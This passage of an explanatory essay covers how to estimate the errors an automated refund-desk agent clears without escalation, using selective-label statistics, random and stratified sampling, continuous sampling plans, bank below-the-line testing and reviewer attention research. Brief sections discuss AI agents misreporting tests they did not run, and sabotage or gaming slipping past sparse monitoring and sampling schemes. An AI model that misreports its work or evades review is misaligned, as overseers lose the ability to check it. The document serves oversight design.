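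The right repair depends on the type of drift. In Oda's experiment, when only the mix had changed, retraining a model used 2,000 labelled cases and raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. After one of the real changes, retraining raised accuracy from 60% to 86%. A refund rule that still gives right answers for a new mix of requests can stay as it is, but the scan rule needs rewriting.

### Recording what the rule took for granted

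Many changes in the right answer come from facts that the record leaves out. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) says such changes are common in tabular data because of missing variables and hidden influences. For the scan rule, the missing variable is who held the scanner. Once the company records it, the move from employees to customers shows up as a change in x, and a rule that requires an employee's scan would send the customers' scans to a reviewer. *When Shift Happens* (2025) reports a similar effect in its data. When the researchers added variables that carried information about a hidden one, the measured change in inputs grew and the change in right answers shrank. Somebody still has to think of the variable, and the list of assumptions in a rule's record is a good place to start.

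Some assumptions concern other software. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes an alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston that reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug. Someone changed the drug's internal code in another system. The alert's rule still used the old code, so the alert stopped working. According to ThinkReliability, a firm that analyses failures, this began in 2009 and staff noticed it in February 2013. To anyone counting alerts, the fault would have looked like a fall in the number of patients overdue for a test. Wright and colleagues found that it is particularly difficult to detect when an alert fails to appear.

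### Policy drift

Political scientists have studied the same process in laws. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, uses "drift" to mean a change in what a policy does without much change to the policy itself. Hacker argued that American welfare programmes covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced, because the rules had not changed as the risks did. Most of the programmes had survived attempts to cut them, and many scholars had concluded that little had changed.

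According to Hacker, much of this drift was deliberate. Opponents of a popular programme could get much of what they wanted by blocking updates to it, without having to repeal it. The manager of a refund desk may likewise prefer an outdated rule that keeps the queue short to a new one that fills it. U.S. Bank's compliance staff knew that the caps hid suspicious activity, and some wanted to change them, but the bank kept them because they let it employ fewer investigators. Anyone investigating a falling rate should therefore ask who knew that a rule had become outdated and who gained from leaving it alone.

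*Litigating Policy Drift* (Hackett, 2023) distinguishes rules that freeze a number from rules that freeze a category. The US federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, and by 2022 inflation had cut its value by 27.4%. In 1864 Congress capped lawyers' fees in veterans' benefit claims at $10 to protect veterans from greedy lawyers. By the time Congress ended the cap in 1988, inflation had made $10 worth so little that many veterans effectively couldn't get a lawyer. An example of a frozen category is the rule that American states could once collect sales tax only from companies with a physical presence in the state, a definition that online shopping made obsolete.

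The refund rules contain both. As prices rise, fewer orders cost less than €50, so the missing-parcel rule covers fewer of them and more go to reviewers, who will probably notice the change. "Scanned as returned" is a frozen category. It can take in more and more requests that it was never meant to cover, and those requests don't reach reviewers. So when the escalation rate has fallen, there is more reason to suspect a rule's wording than its amounts.

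Hackett also points out that there is no neutral standard for deciding when a policy needs updating, since the same rule can look stable to one person and outdated to another. The definition of real drift has the same problem because it depends on what a competent reviewer would decide, and reviewers may have become stricter while the facts stayed the same. If they now refuse a request they granted in month 1, the company has to find out whether the facts or the reviewers changed before it rewrites the rule.

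### Errors that leave no record

When the agent escalates a request unnecessarily, a reviewer sees it, finds it tedious and may propose a rule to prevent the next one. But if the agent clears a request it should have escalated, usually nobody finds out, so nobody proposes a rule to escalate similar requests. This one-sided feedback lowers the escalation rate even if the agent never improves.

In 2000 the computer scientists Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied one-sided feedback as the "apple tasting" problem. In *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021), a learner looks at apples one at a time and decides which to taste. Tasting shows whether an apple is good or bad, but a tasted apple cannot be sold. The learner wants to catch the bad apples without wasting good ones, and finds out nothing about the apples it sells untasted. Escalating a case corresponds to tasting an apple. *Self-Directed Apple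 Tasting* (2026) uses a star in the learner's history for each untasted apple, since it has no label. In this notation, the refund desk's history for month 18 has 20 labels and 9,980 stars.

Later results show that learning is still possible with one-sided feedback. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that any class of problems learnable in the easiest standard setting, where the right answer is shown every time, remains learnable when the learner sees the answers only for apples it tastes. But the learner has to choose which apples to taste with learning in mind. One of the original algorithms, as *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) explains, tastes a random selection of the apples that it expects to be fine. A refund agent that escalates only the cases its rules leave open does not choose cases for learning. The 2024 proof also assumes that one fixed rule links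 an apple's look to its quality, so its guarantee does not hold under real drift.

The same gap spoils attempts to measure a system's accuracy from its own records. Lakkaraju and colleagues described it in 2017 as the selective labels problem, with bail as their example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have come to court or committed another crime. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have long used the term verification bias for a closely related problem, in which estimates of a test's accuracy can go wrong when only selected patients get the definitive test.

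Suppose reviewers at the refund desk decide every request they receive correctly, and nobody knows the right answer for the rest. The share of all requests that ended in the right decision could then be anywhere from 20% to 100% in month 1, and anywhere from 0.2% to 100% in month 18. Without further assumptions, the lowest possible share is the escalation rate, so the company can prove less about its system each time the rate falls.

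Statisticians can sometimes narrow such a range to a single figure. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) does so under two assumptions. Among cases with the same recorded details, those with a known answer must not differ systematically from those without one. There must also be some chance of learning the answer for every type of case, a condition called overlap. A standing rule breaks overlap because the agent clears every request that matches the rule, so no one learns the right answer for any request of that type. Deliberately sending some of the cleared requests to a reviewer restores overlap.

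Another method uses disagreement between decision-makers. When a lenient judge releases a defendant whom a stricter judge would have detained, the outcome of that release becomes known. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) observes that the method depends on cases where people disagree. It could work on the records from month 1, when four reviewers decided requests in their own ways, but not on those from month 18, when one agent applied the same rules to everybody.

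A company records some outcomes whether or not a person reviewed the case. In the Alibaba experiment, Wang and colleagues could see whether customers came back about the same problem. The rate of repeat contacts was six percentage points higher in chats where a supervisor took over only after the customer had become upset than in comparable chats that people handled from the start, so the measure does pick up poor service. A refund desk could track repeat contacts, complaints and reversed payments in the same way. None of these would reveal a customer who gave up after being wrongly refused a refund, or one who was happy to get a refund they weren't owed.

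Complaints also arrive late. Solozobov puts the wait for a confirmed answer at 30 to 180 days for card fraud and 12 to 36 months for loans. If complaints have stayed flat since the desk adopted a rule last month, that is very weak evidence for the rule.

The number of known errors also depends heavily on how hard people look for them. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) records 118 failures by AI agents that edited a personal collection of documents. The largest group was 48 outdated statements, 35 of which came to light on a single day, when the author ran two full audits. Each automatic check that the author added stopped one form of outdated text, but another form turned up within nine days. The record covers only one person's files over six weeks. Still, a company that graphed these failures would see quiet weeks followed by a crisis, although many of the errors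 had been there for some time.

### Estimating how many new kinds of request arrive

Rules written for familiar requests may also be clearing unfamiliar ones. A statistical estimate that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, gives a rough check. *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011) states it as follows. Take a sample of n cases, sort them into kinds, and count the kinds that occur exactly once, N₁. Then

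chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / n

To see why, we can set aside one case from the sample at random and look for others of its kind. There will be none only if that kind occurred once, so the share of cases whose kind occurred only once estimates how often the next case will be of a kind not yet in the sample.

Suppose someone sorts the 10,000 requests of month 17 and finds 30 kinds that occurred once. The chance that the next request is of a new kind is 30/10,000, or 0.3%, so about 30 of the 10,000 requests in month 18 should be of kinds that month 17 did not contain. Some may resemble each other. For the number of different new kinds in a second sample of the same size, Good and Toulmin's extension of the method gives

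N₁ − N₂ + N₃ − …

where N₂ is the number of kinds that occurred twice, and so on. With N₂ = 8, N₃ = 3 and no kinds that occurred four or more times without being common, the answer is about 25. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) notes that this estimate performs well for up to as many new cases as the original sample held and can become unstable beyond that.

The agent escalated only 20 requests in month 18, when an estimated 30 requests were of new kinds. Even if all 20 were new, the agent would have cleared about ten new requests under rules written for something else. One month is not enough to be sure, because chance could put the true number of new requests anywhere between about 15 and 45. If the estimate stays near 30 and escalations stay near 20 for six months, chance becomes a poor explanation for the gap.

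The check relies on the assumption in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) that cases are independent draws from one unknown distribution. A refund desk's cases don't meet this condition at Christmas, or when a warehouse fire produces 200 linked claims. Because the population must be stable, the estimate is least reliable just after the company launches a product or changes courier, which is when new kinds of request are most likely. Some kinds of request that were absent in month 17 may have had a sound rule since month 3. Counting over the whole history would avoid false alarms about them, but the population is less likely to have stayed stable for 17 months than for one.

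The person who sorts the requests must also do so without relying on the rules that cleared them. If the agent labels each request by the rule that cleared it, a new kind of request gets an old label and N₁ falls towards zero. Two requests should generally get different labels only when the difference between them would make a reviewer reconsider the decision. If the labels include the customer's street, nearly every request counts as a new kind, and if the only labels are "missing" and "damaged", almost none does.

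A return that a customer scanned at a locker would probably still be filed under "scanned return", so the check would miss it. To find errors like this, someone has to open the cleared requests and decide them again.

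## Sampling the cases that nobody escalated

The most direct way to estimate how many cases a system misses is deliberate sampling, in which people decide a random selection of its cleared cases again. If the refund company draws 300 of the 9,980 requests that the agent cleared in month 18, every request has the same 3% chance of selection, whichever rule cleared it and however sure the agent was. The share of missed cases in the sample is therefore an unbiased estimate of the share among all 9,980. Complaints and alarms can't provide this estimate, because many missed cases lead to neither.

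A random sample can also turn up errors that nobody thought to look for. In the locker example, 59 of the month's 990 scanned returns held the wrong item or nothing. A random sample of 300 cases has an 84% chance of including at least one of the 59. The record shows only a normal scan, so the reviewer then has to find out what the parcel contained.

### Drawing the sample

Ordinary program code should pick the cases for human review, after the agent has decided them. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) argue in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* that letting the agent pick is a mistake. They told four language models to send about 1% of customer requests to human review, chosen at random. GPT-6 Sol picked 17 requests from one batch of 1,008, all of them among the 18 with the lowest ID numbers. Anyone who controlled the ID numbers could therefore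 have avoided review, even though the rate looks acceptable. The other three models picked none, two and four from another batch of the same size.

Telling the models not to use the ID or any other field made the sampling worse, because all four then picked nothing. But when each request came with a random number, they followed it in at least 1,004 of 1,008 answers. Ezaki and colleagues used invented requests and gave the models no tools, so an agent that can run code might do better. Even so, code that can draw the random numbers can also select the cases without involving the agent.

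Reviewers should decide each sampled case before they see the agent's answer, since agreeing with an answer takes less effort than working one out. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei et al., 2026) describes a strict version of this for a food-delivery company's customer service agent. A separate AI model inspects the agent's conversations around the clock. It sees the dialogue, the order data and the policy that applied, but not existing quality scores or the version of the agent. A judge that saw those labels could copy them instead of judging what the agent did, and people can do the same. So a reviewer at the refund desk should get the file as it stood when the agent decided, without the decision or the name of the rule. Mixing sampled requests with escalated ones also keeps reviewers from assuming that a request is probably fine because the agent cleared it.

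The reviewer should say how they would decide the request and whether a person should have seen it. The agent may have reached the right answer by luck in a case it should have escalated. The best reviewers are people who decided such requests before the rules were introduced, because they know what an ordinary missing-parcel claim looks like.

The company then records every disagreement, with the request, the version of the rule, both answers and the reviewer's reasons. Someone else should check who was right and why the error happened. Jiang and colleagues distinguish errors by the agent from faulty policies, broken tools, mistaken judges and technical failures. Where they can, they replay the case and change one component at a time. They also keep a separate category for cases that nobody can settle. If ten of the 300 refund requests fall into that category, the company can't conclude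 that the sample has no missed cases. If all ten are missed cases, the true rate could be above 5%.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the reviewers find no missed cases in a random sample of n. If the true share of missed cases is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

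With 300 clean cases, the bound is 1%. The agent cleared 9,980 requests, so it could still be missing about 100 a month, which is five times the 20 it escalated. Even if all 20 deserved a person's attention, reviewers might be seeing only one in six of the requests that they should see. (An exact calculation, which allows for the fact that the sample is 3% of the whole, gives 97 instead of 100.)

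Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) used this bound in *Beyond Simulations* on real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Most of the researchers work at Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. They drew 600 conversations at random from 20,000, and clinicians read them blind. Six involved suicide or self-harm, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in all six. With no failures in 600 conversations, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.5%, or 100 of the 20,000.

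An AI judge also searched all 20,000 conversations and flagged 800. Clinicians read the flagged conversations that the product's own safety classifier had not caught. In three of them, the user had talked about self-harm and the chatbot had given no crisis resources. A random sample of 600 conversations would have had only a 9% chance of including any of these three. But the search cannot replace the random sample, because it finds only what the judge flags. The judge flagged all six relevant conversations in the random sample, but with so few cases, its true detection rate could be as low as 54%.

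When a sample does contain missed cases, the company can use them to estimate the total. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of faults in the software that runs AI models, did this with reports that its initial filter had discarded. Two reviewers independently read 600 of these reports and found four that belonged in the study. This gave an estimate of 45 wrongly discarded reports, with a 95% interval from 14 to 111. The study had kept 264 relevant reports, so the interval implies that its filter caught between 70% and 95% of all the relevant ones. At the refund desk, one missed case in a sample of 300 would give a best estimate of 33 missed cases a month and an upper bound of nearly 160.

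Ruling out a lower rate of missed cases takes a much larger sample. The table shows how many cases the refund desk would have to check, without finding a miss, to rule out each rate with 95% confidence.

| Rate to rule out | Missed cases a month | Clean cases needed | Time at 300 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 300 | 1 month |
| 0.5% | 50 | 600 | 2 months |
| 0.2% | 20 | 1,500 | 5 months |
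| 0.1% | 10 | 3,000 | 10 months |
| 0.01% | 1 | 30,000 | More than 8 years |

Adding months together makes sense only if the rules and the requests stay much the same. Ten clean months would show little about the scan rule if the company installed the lockers in the ninth.

The upper bound on the error rate depends on the number of cases checked and hardly at all on the percentage checked, unless the sample is a large part of the whole. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, an opinion piece, describes a hypothetical insurer whose output grows from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 while its review team stays the same size. The share that people check keeps falling, although the insurer can still point to a documented review process. If the team checks 100 decisions a week and finds nothing wrong, the bound is about 3% both before and after the growth. But 3%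 means up to 30 wrong decisions a week before and up to 150 after, so the potential harm is five times as large. A company that wants to limit the number of missed cases, and not just their rate, has to check more as it grows.

### Checking more where errors are likelier

In stratified sampling, a company divides its cleared cases into groups, called strata, and samples each separately. It can then check more cases from the groups where it suspects errors or where errors would do more harm.

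Suppose the refund company has begun to worry about the lockers. It checks 150 of the 990 scanned returns and 150 of the other 8,990 cleared requests. Reviewers find nine missed cases among the returns and one among the rest. That makes ten in 300, or 3.3%, which would mean 333 missed cases a month if the sample had been purely random. But the company checked returns at a much higher rate than other requests, so it has to correct for that. The correction divides each missed case by its chance of selection:

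estimated missed cases = Σ 1/π_i

where the sum runs over the missed cases in the sample and π_i is the chance that case i had of being selected. Each sampled return stands for 990/150 = 6.6 returns, and each of the other sampled requests stands for about 60. The estimate is 9 × 6.6 + 1 × 60, or about 119 missed cases a month. Half of it rests on a single request, so another month's sample could give a very different figure.

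This design estimates the total no more precisely than a purely random sample of 300 would, because both have a standard error of about 63. Its advantage is that it gives the company ten missed cases to study instead of three or four.

The split that estimates the total most precisely is known as Neyman allocation. It makes the sample from each stratum proportional to

N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h))

where N_h is the number of cases in the stratum and p_h is its rate of missed cases. With the rates just found, the company would next check 73 scanned returns and 227 other requests, which lowers the standard error to about 56. Most of the checking moves back to the apparently safe requests, because there are so many of them that a small error in their rate changes the total a lot.

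*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to labels that an AI model had given to LinkedIn records. Readers checked 350 records blind and found 62 that the model should have flagged and eight that it had flagged wrongly. The misses caused an estimated 91% of the bias in the study's results, so the paper's procedure assigns the next round of checks to unflagged records. After the researchers added a rule about location, misses caused only about half of the bias, and the procedure divides the next round between flagged and unflagged records. Both estimates have wide intervals (the first runs from 58% to 99%), so a pilot of this size can only roughly indicate where to check next.

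Every stratum should have some chance of selection, however safe it looks. Jiang and colleagues divide their inspection between the most suspicious conversations, those close to the threshold for suspicion, and some with low scores or of rare types. They argue that checking only the top scores would entrench the screening model's past biases, while purely random checking would devote most of a resource-intensive process to uninformative cases. They include low-scoring conversations to find new kinds of failure. For the refund desk, a sensible division of 300 checks might be 200 aimed at particular worries and 100 drawn at random from everything the agent cleared. If the 100 contain no errors, they alone put an upper bound of 3% on the error rate among cleared cases. That bound is loose, but it doesn't depend on guessing correctly where the errors are.

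A targeted check without weights can give a lower bound on the true failure rate. Jiang and colleagues report one, calculated by dividing the number of confirmed failures by the number of all conversations, including the many that nobody examined closely. The bound holds as long as the confirmed failures are real, but a manager who read it as an estimate would be too optimistic.

A model's predictions can make an estimate from a random sample more precise. Suppose a model estimates the chance that each cleared request is a missed case, and these chances add up to 80 over the month. In a random sample of 300, the model predicted 2.4 missed cases and reviewers found three. The shortfall of 0.6, scaled up by 9,980/300, adds 20, so the corrected estimate is 100. This estimate varies less than one from the sample alone if the model is good. If the model is poor, the correction still removes its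 bias, but the estimate is only about as precise as one from the sample alone.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) tested a version of this method in simulations. Combining predictions with human labels on a random 12% of the agents' current runs gave an average error of about 0.02. An alternative that relied on separate calibration labels had an error of 0.19 with 600 labels and 0.08 with 4,800, because most of the current runs were of kinds with too few labels. Checking some of this month's requests is therefore likely to be more useful than a large archive of old rulings. But an error of 0.02, or two percentage points, is small enough for estimating an agent's success rate and far too large for estimating a missed-case rate of 1%.

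### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

A fixed monthly sample does not grow when a rule starts to fail. In 1943 Harold Dodge, one of the founders of statistical quality control, published a plan for factory lines that adjusts the amount of checking as it goes. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes the two steps:

1. Check every item until i items in a row are free of defects.
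2. Then check only a fraction f of the items. As soon as one is defective, return to step 1.

At the refund desk, the items would be cleared requests and the defects would be missed cases. With i = 100 and f = 5%, reviewers check every cleared request until 100 in a row are clean, then check one in twenty. When they find a missed case, they go back to checking every request.

If each item has the same chance p of being defective, independently of the others, the average length of each step follows from i, f and p. Getting i clean items in a row takes (1 − (1 − p)^i) / (p(1 − p)^i) items on average. Finding a defect during step 2 takes 1/(fp) items, of which reviewers check the fraction f. Dividing the items checked by all the items that pass gives the average fraction checked:

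F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

For the refund desk this means:

| Missed-case rate before checking | Share checked | Requests checked a month | Missed cases left a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 499 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 5.5% | 549 | 9 |
| 1% | 12.6% | 1,255 | 87 |
| 2% | 28.4% | 2,835 | 143 |
| 5% | 89.9% | 8,971 | 50 |

Under this plan, the amount of checking rises automatically with the error rate. The escalation rate can fall towards zero as rules accumulate, but people keep checking 5% of cleared requests even if they have found nothing wrong for years.

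The last column rises and then falls because reviewers check nearly everything when a system is bad enough. In the worst case, about 2.5% of requests are missed cases, and roughly 1.5% still get through on average. Dodge called this maximum the average outgoing quality limit, and a company can set it by choosing i and f. The limit holds only if reviewers recognise every missed case they check and the company corrects it. The refund company can correct a missed case as long as it can still cancel the payment.

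The plan is slow to react to small changes. If the missed-case rate jumps to 2% while reviewers are checking one request in twenty, the agent will handle about 1,000 requests, on average, before reviewers find the first missed case. That is three days' work for the agent, and about 20 missed cases will have occurred by then. If the rate rises only to 0.1%, finding the first one takes 20,000 requests, or two months.

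A customer who knows how the plan works could also exploit it. In *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, Lieberman (1953) proved that the plan still guarantees a limit when the defect rate is not stable, but a higher one. Hryniewicz describes the worst case as an "evil demon" who tries to outsmart the inspector. Suppose every request is honest while reviewers check everything, and every request is a false claim once reviewers check only one in twenty. On average, 19 false claims get through before reviewers catch one, and reviewers then check 100 honest requests before they resume sampling. So 19 of every 120 requests are undetected fraud, or nearly 16%, compared with 1.5% under stable conditions. Few fraudsters could coordinate so well, but the company should keep secret whether reviewers are checking everything or sampling. It should also choose the one in twenty at random. A factory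 can check every twentieth item, but a customer or an employee might work out the count.

Returning to full checking after a single defect is disruptive, and Hryniewicz considers this the plan's weakest point. Dodge and Torrey published two variants in 1951. Under CSP-2, full checking resumes only if a second defect turns up soon after the first. CSP-3 adds a check of the next four items after any defect, to protect against a sudden deterioration. Multi-level plans reduce the fraction checked further after each clean run. A refund desk with four reviewers would probably need CSP-2, since it can't find people for thousands of extra checks at a day's notice.

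The company also has to decide which rules to treat as one production line. A missed case under the missing-parcel rule is a poor reason to check every damaged-goods claim, which favors a separate plan for each rule. But a rule that decides 14 requests a month would need more than seven months to reach 100 clean cases in a row. In simulations by Mayureesawan, the formula for the average fraction was a very good approximation for runs of at least 2,000 items, and this rule would take almost twelve years to decide that many requests. Small rules should therefore share a plan with similar ones or start with a lower i. The scan rule, with 990 requests a month, is large enough for its own plan.

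Events other than defects can also justify a return to full checking. Insurance Thought Leadership recommends more scrutiny after a material change to the model or data, a rise in complaints, or the launch of a new product. If the refund desk had gone back to checking every scanned return when the lockers arrived, it would have found a wrong or empty parcel after about 17 returns, on average.

### Below-the-line testing in banks

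Banks already sample cases that their software clears. Their monitoring systems raise an alert when a transaction or pattern of transactions crosses a threshold. In below-the-line testing, staff examine some activity that falls just below the threshold.

In *Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing* (2021), the central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) advises institutions with larger transaction volumes to consider "above-the-line and below-the-line testing", in which they raise and lower their thresholds in a test environment and measure the results. The stated purpose is to calibrate the rules better and reduce false alarms. The guidance does not specify a sample size.

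U.S. Bank ran below-the-line tests of its alert thresholds. According to FinCEN, the tests were meant to determine whether the thresholds should be lowered. They served that purpose well, since about half of the transactions tested in one year turned out to need reporting.

The bank's managers did not act on the results. In 2009, the officer in charge of preventing money laundering warned the chief compliance officer that a regulator could easily argue that the tests should lead to more investigations. FinCEN concluded that the bank ended the tests in 2012 because they kept exposing the problem. The following year, the chief compliance officer removed references to the alert limits from a presentation that staff had prepared for the chief executive. FinCEN set a penalty of $185 million for the bank and later one of $450,000 for Michael LaFontaine, its former chief operational risk officer.

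Anyone who sets up deliberate sampling should therefore decide beforehand how to respond to each possible result. The refund company might suspend a rule after two missed cases in a month, and send the results directly to somebody whose budget does not depend on keeping the queue short. Managers are unlikely to agree on such a threshold once they know how it will affect them.

Below-the-line testing is also narrower than a random sample. It works when risk rises smoothly with the score, so that the worst of the cleared cases lie just under the threshold. In the Ash study, the AI judge flagged 318 conversations in only one or two of four runs, just below the cut-off that the company later adopted. Clinicians read the ones that the safety classifier had not caught and found no failures. All three known failures had higher scores. A scanned return from a locker might have a fraud score of almost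 zero, so lowering the threshold a little would not reach it.

### Sampling what AI agents do

Some companies sample the work of AI agents in the same way. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found teams that have an AI judge rate its confidence in each agent response. The teams send low-confidence responses to experts and randomly sample high-confidence ones for ongoing checks. The study does not report how large these samples are or what the checks found.

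People at the largest AI companies see very little of what their agents do, and only work that has already raised suspicion. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the public figures. AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of these after further automatic filtering. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week in total. Reading 50 flagged transcripts can show how often the monitors raise false alarms, but it gives no information about the transcripts they did not flag.

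Anthropic could also have people read a random sample of unflagged transcripts. If they read 3,000 a week and found nothing wrong, the upper bound on the share of bad transcripts would be 0.1%, which still allows 50,000 to 100,000 bad transcripts a week. Such a sample would reveal common faults, such as agents that often report tests they did not run, but it would almost certainly contain no sabotage. Pistillo and colleagues instead propose planting known flaws to see whether monitors and reviewers catch them.

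### Low yields, costs and reviewers' mistakes

Sampling cleared requests is useful even when reviewers rarely find a missed case. If one request in a thousand is a missed case, reviewers will read about a thousand to find one, and they may object that most of this work is pointless. But each clean request they read lowers the upper bound on the share of missed cases. Finding a missed case is also worth more than the single correction, because it points to a rule. Reviewers can then check the other 13 or so requests that the same rule decided that month, which are far more likely to contain errors than another random sample. They may also find many more missed cases than anyone expects, as U.S. Bank discovered.

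Cost is a more serious objection, because halving the bound on the error rate means doubling the sample. Companies can spend less by checking less often where a long record is clean, as long as every case still has some chance of being selected. They can also use cheaper evidence of the right answer, such as what a warehouse worker finds on opening the parcel, instead of having a reviewer study the file.

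A company can have another AI model do the checking, as Jiang and colleagues do on a large scale. An AI reviewer can read every cleared request, where people could read 3%, but it may not check carefully when errors are rare. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed drafts of figures from company accounts and could look up the original statements. When the error rate was 2%, it looked up nothing in three-quarters of its reviews. The model tended to check everything or nothing, and switched at about the point where the costs stated in its instructions made checking worthwhile. In another of the experiments, it corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it had looked up a line that exposed one. The problem was therefore that it checked too little, and a company can require the lookups. People should still check a random sample of what the AI reviewer passes, since it may miss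 the same errors as the agent.

Human reviewers also overlook errors. If they recognise only a share s of the missed cases they review, a sample of n in which they find no errors gives an upper bound of about 3/(sn). At s = 80%, the bound for 300 clean requests is 1.25%, or 125 missed cases a month. The true share may be much lower. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write up medical consultations, cites a vendor's comparison in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. If every error the automated reviewer found was real, the clinicians caught about a quarter, and the same share at the refund desk would raise the bound to 4%, or 400 missed cases a month. The vendor had a reason to publish a result that favoured its tool, and some of the extra errors may not have mattered to a patient, but a company still should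 not assume that s is close to 1.

Having two people review the same requests separately gives a rough estimate of s. Suppose each finds six missed cases, and four of these are the same. Each has found four of the other's six, so s is about two thirds, and the sample probably contains about nine missed cases, one more than the eight they found between them. These estimates are too optimistic if some errors are hard for everyone to see.

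Reviewers can also wrongly object to sound decisions. If they do so 2% of the time, a sample of 300 will contain about six false alarms, twice the number of real missed cases at a rate of 1%. Getting a second opinion on every disagreement removes most of these false alarms and takes little work, because there are so few disagreements. In the Ash study, two clinicians agreed on 332 of 343 conversations, and a third psychologist settled the other 11.

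Careful reading doesn't help when the file looks normal. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation study of American food assistance, assumes that an AI system cannot flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because the omission leaves no trace in the documents. A human reviewer with the same documents would not see it either. Someone therefore has to collect new evidence for part of the sample. At the refund desk, reviewers might ring the customer, ask the courier for a photograph of the delivery or open the returned parcel. Investigating thirty requests this way could reveal more about the scan rule than reading 300 files.

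Some harms are too rare to detect with a sample of any practical size. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000, the refund desk would have to check 300,000 requests and find no harm, and it receives fewer than that in two years. A company can also search all of its records for signs of such a harm, as in the Ash study, and check every case above a certain amount. Neither method finds a harm that falls below that amount and leaves no sign in the records. If even one instance would be unacceptable, a person should have to approve any action that could cause it, or a fixed limit should make that action impossible.

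## Keeping reviewers attentive when problems are rare

The share s of missed cases that reviewers recognise depends partly on how often they see one. If the refund company samples 300 cleared requests a month and 1% are missed cases, each of its four reviewers reads 75 requests and sees fewer than one missed case a month on average. Many experiments show that people overlook a larger share of problems when problems are rare. Each reviewer also decides five escalated requests a month, and there is far less research on that task.

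### Why people miss rare problems

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for targets in a simulated airport baggage screening task. When half of the images contained a target, the volunteers missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, which lists many later replications.

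Earlier research on vigilance found something similar. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. But as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, signals in vigilance experiments appear only briefly, whereas a screener can look at an image for as long as necessary. A refund file also stays on the screen until the reviewer decides, so the baggage experiment is the closer comparison.

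Experts miss rare targets too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 healthy ones to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 images, half of which showed cancer, in a single session and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. They knew this session was an experiment, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. If anything, though, one would expect radiologists to take more care in the clinic, where they believed every patient was real.

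How often each kind of target appears also seems to affect how well people detect it. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found that detection rose roughly with the logarithm of a target's frequency. Players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If the refund desk's 1% of missed cases consists of ten kinds of error at 0.1% each, reviewers may overlook more of them than the overall rate would suggest.

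*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People could still tell targets from other items about as well, but they demanded more evidence before reporting one. Their threshold for reporting a target rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true effect is probably smaller, because the less precise studies tended to report the largest shifts. Few of the studies tested targets rarer than 1%.

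A higher threshold can be a sensible response to rarity. Suppose a reviewer's overall suspicion of a request is a number that varies around 0 for sound decisions and around d for missed cases, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The threshold that keeps the total cost of errors lowest is

x* = d/2 + (1/d) · ln( (1 − p)/p · F/M )

where p is the share of missed cases, F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of overlooking a missed case. With d = 2 and equal costs, the best threshold is 1 when half the requests are missed cases, and the reviewer overlooks 16% of them. When 1% are missed cases, the best threshold is 3.3, and the reviewer overlooks 90%. It returns to 1 only if overlooking a missed case costs 99 times as much as a false alarm.

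Reviewers decide whether to object based on the consequences for themselves. A mistaken objection takes up a colleague's time and may be embarrassing, while a missed error usually has no consequences for the reviewer who missed it. A company that wants reviewers to find more errors should therefore make it easy to object and not count overruled objections against them.

Some misses may just be slips. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that many misses disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Someone who has pressed "no target" fifty times may press it again before noticing what is on the screen. The refund desk could easily guard against such slips by holding each reviewer's decisions until the end of the session, so the reviewer can change them.

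### Monitoring a machine that performs steadily

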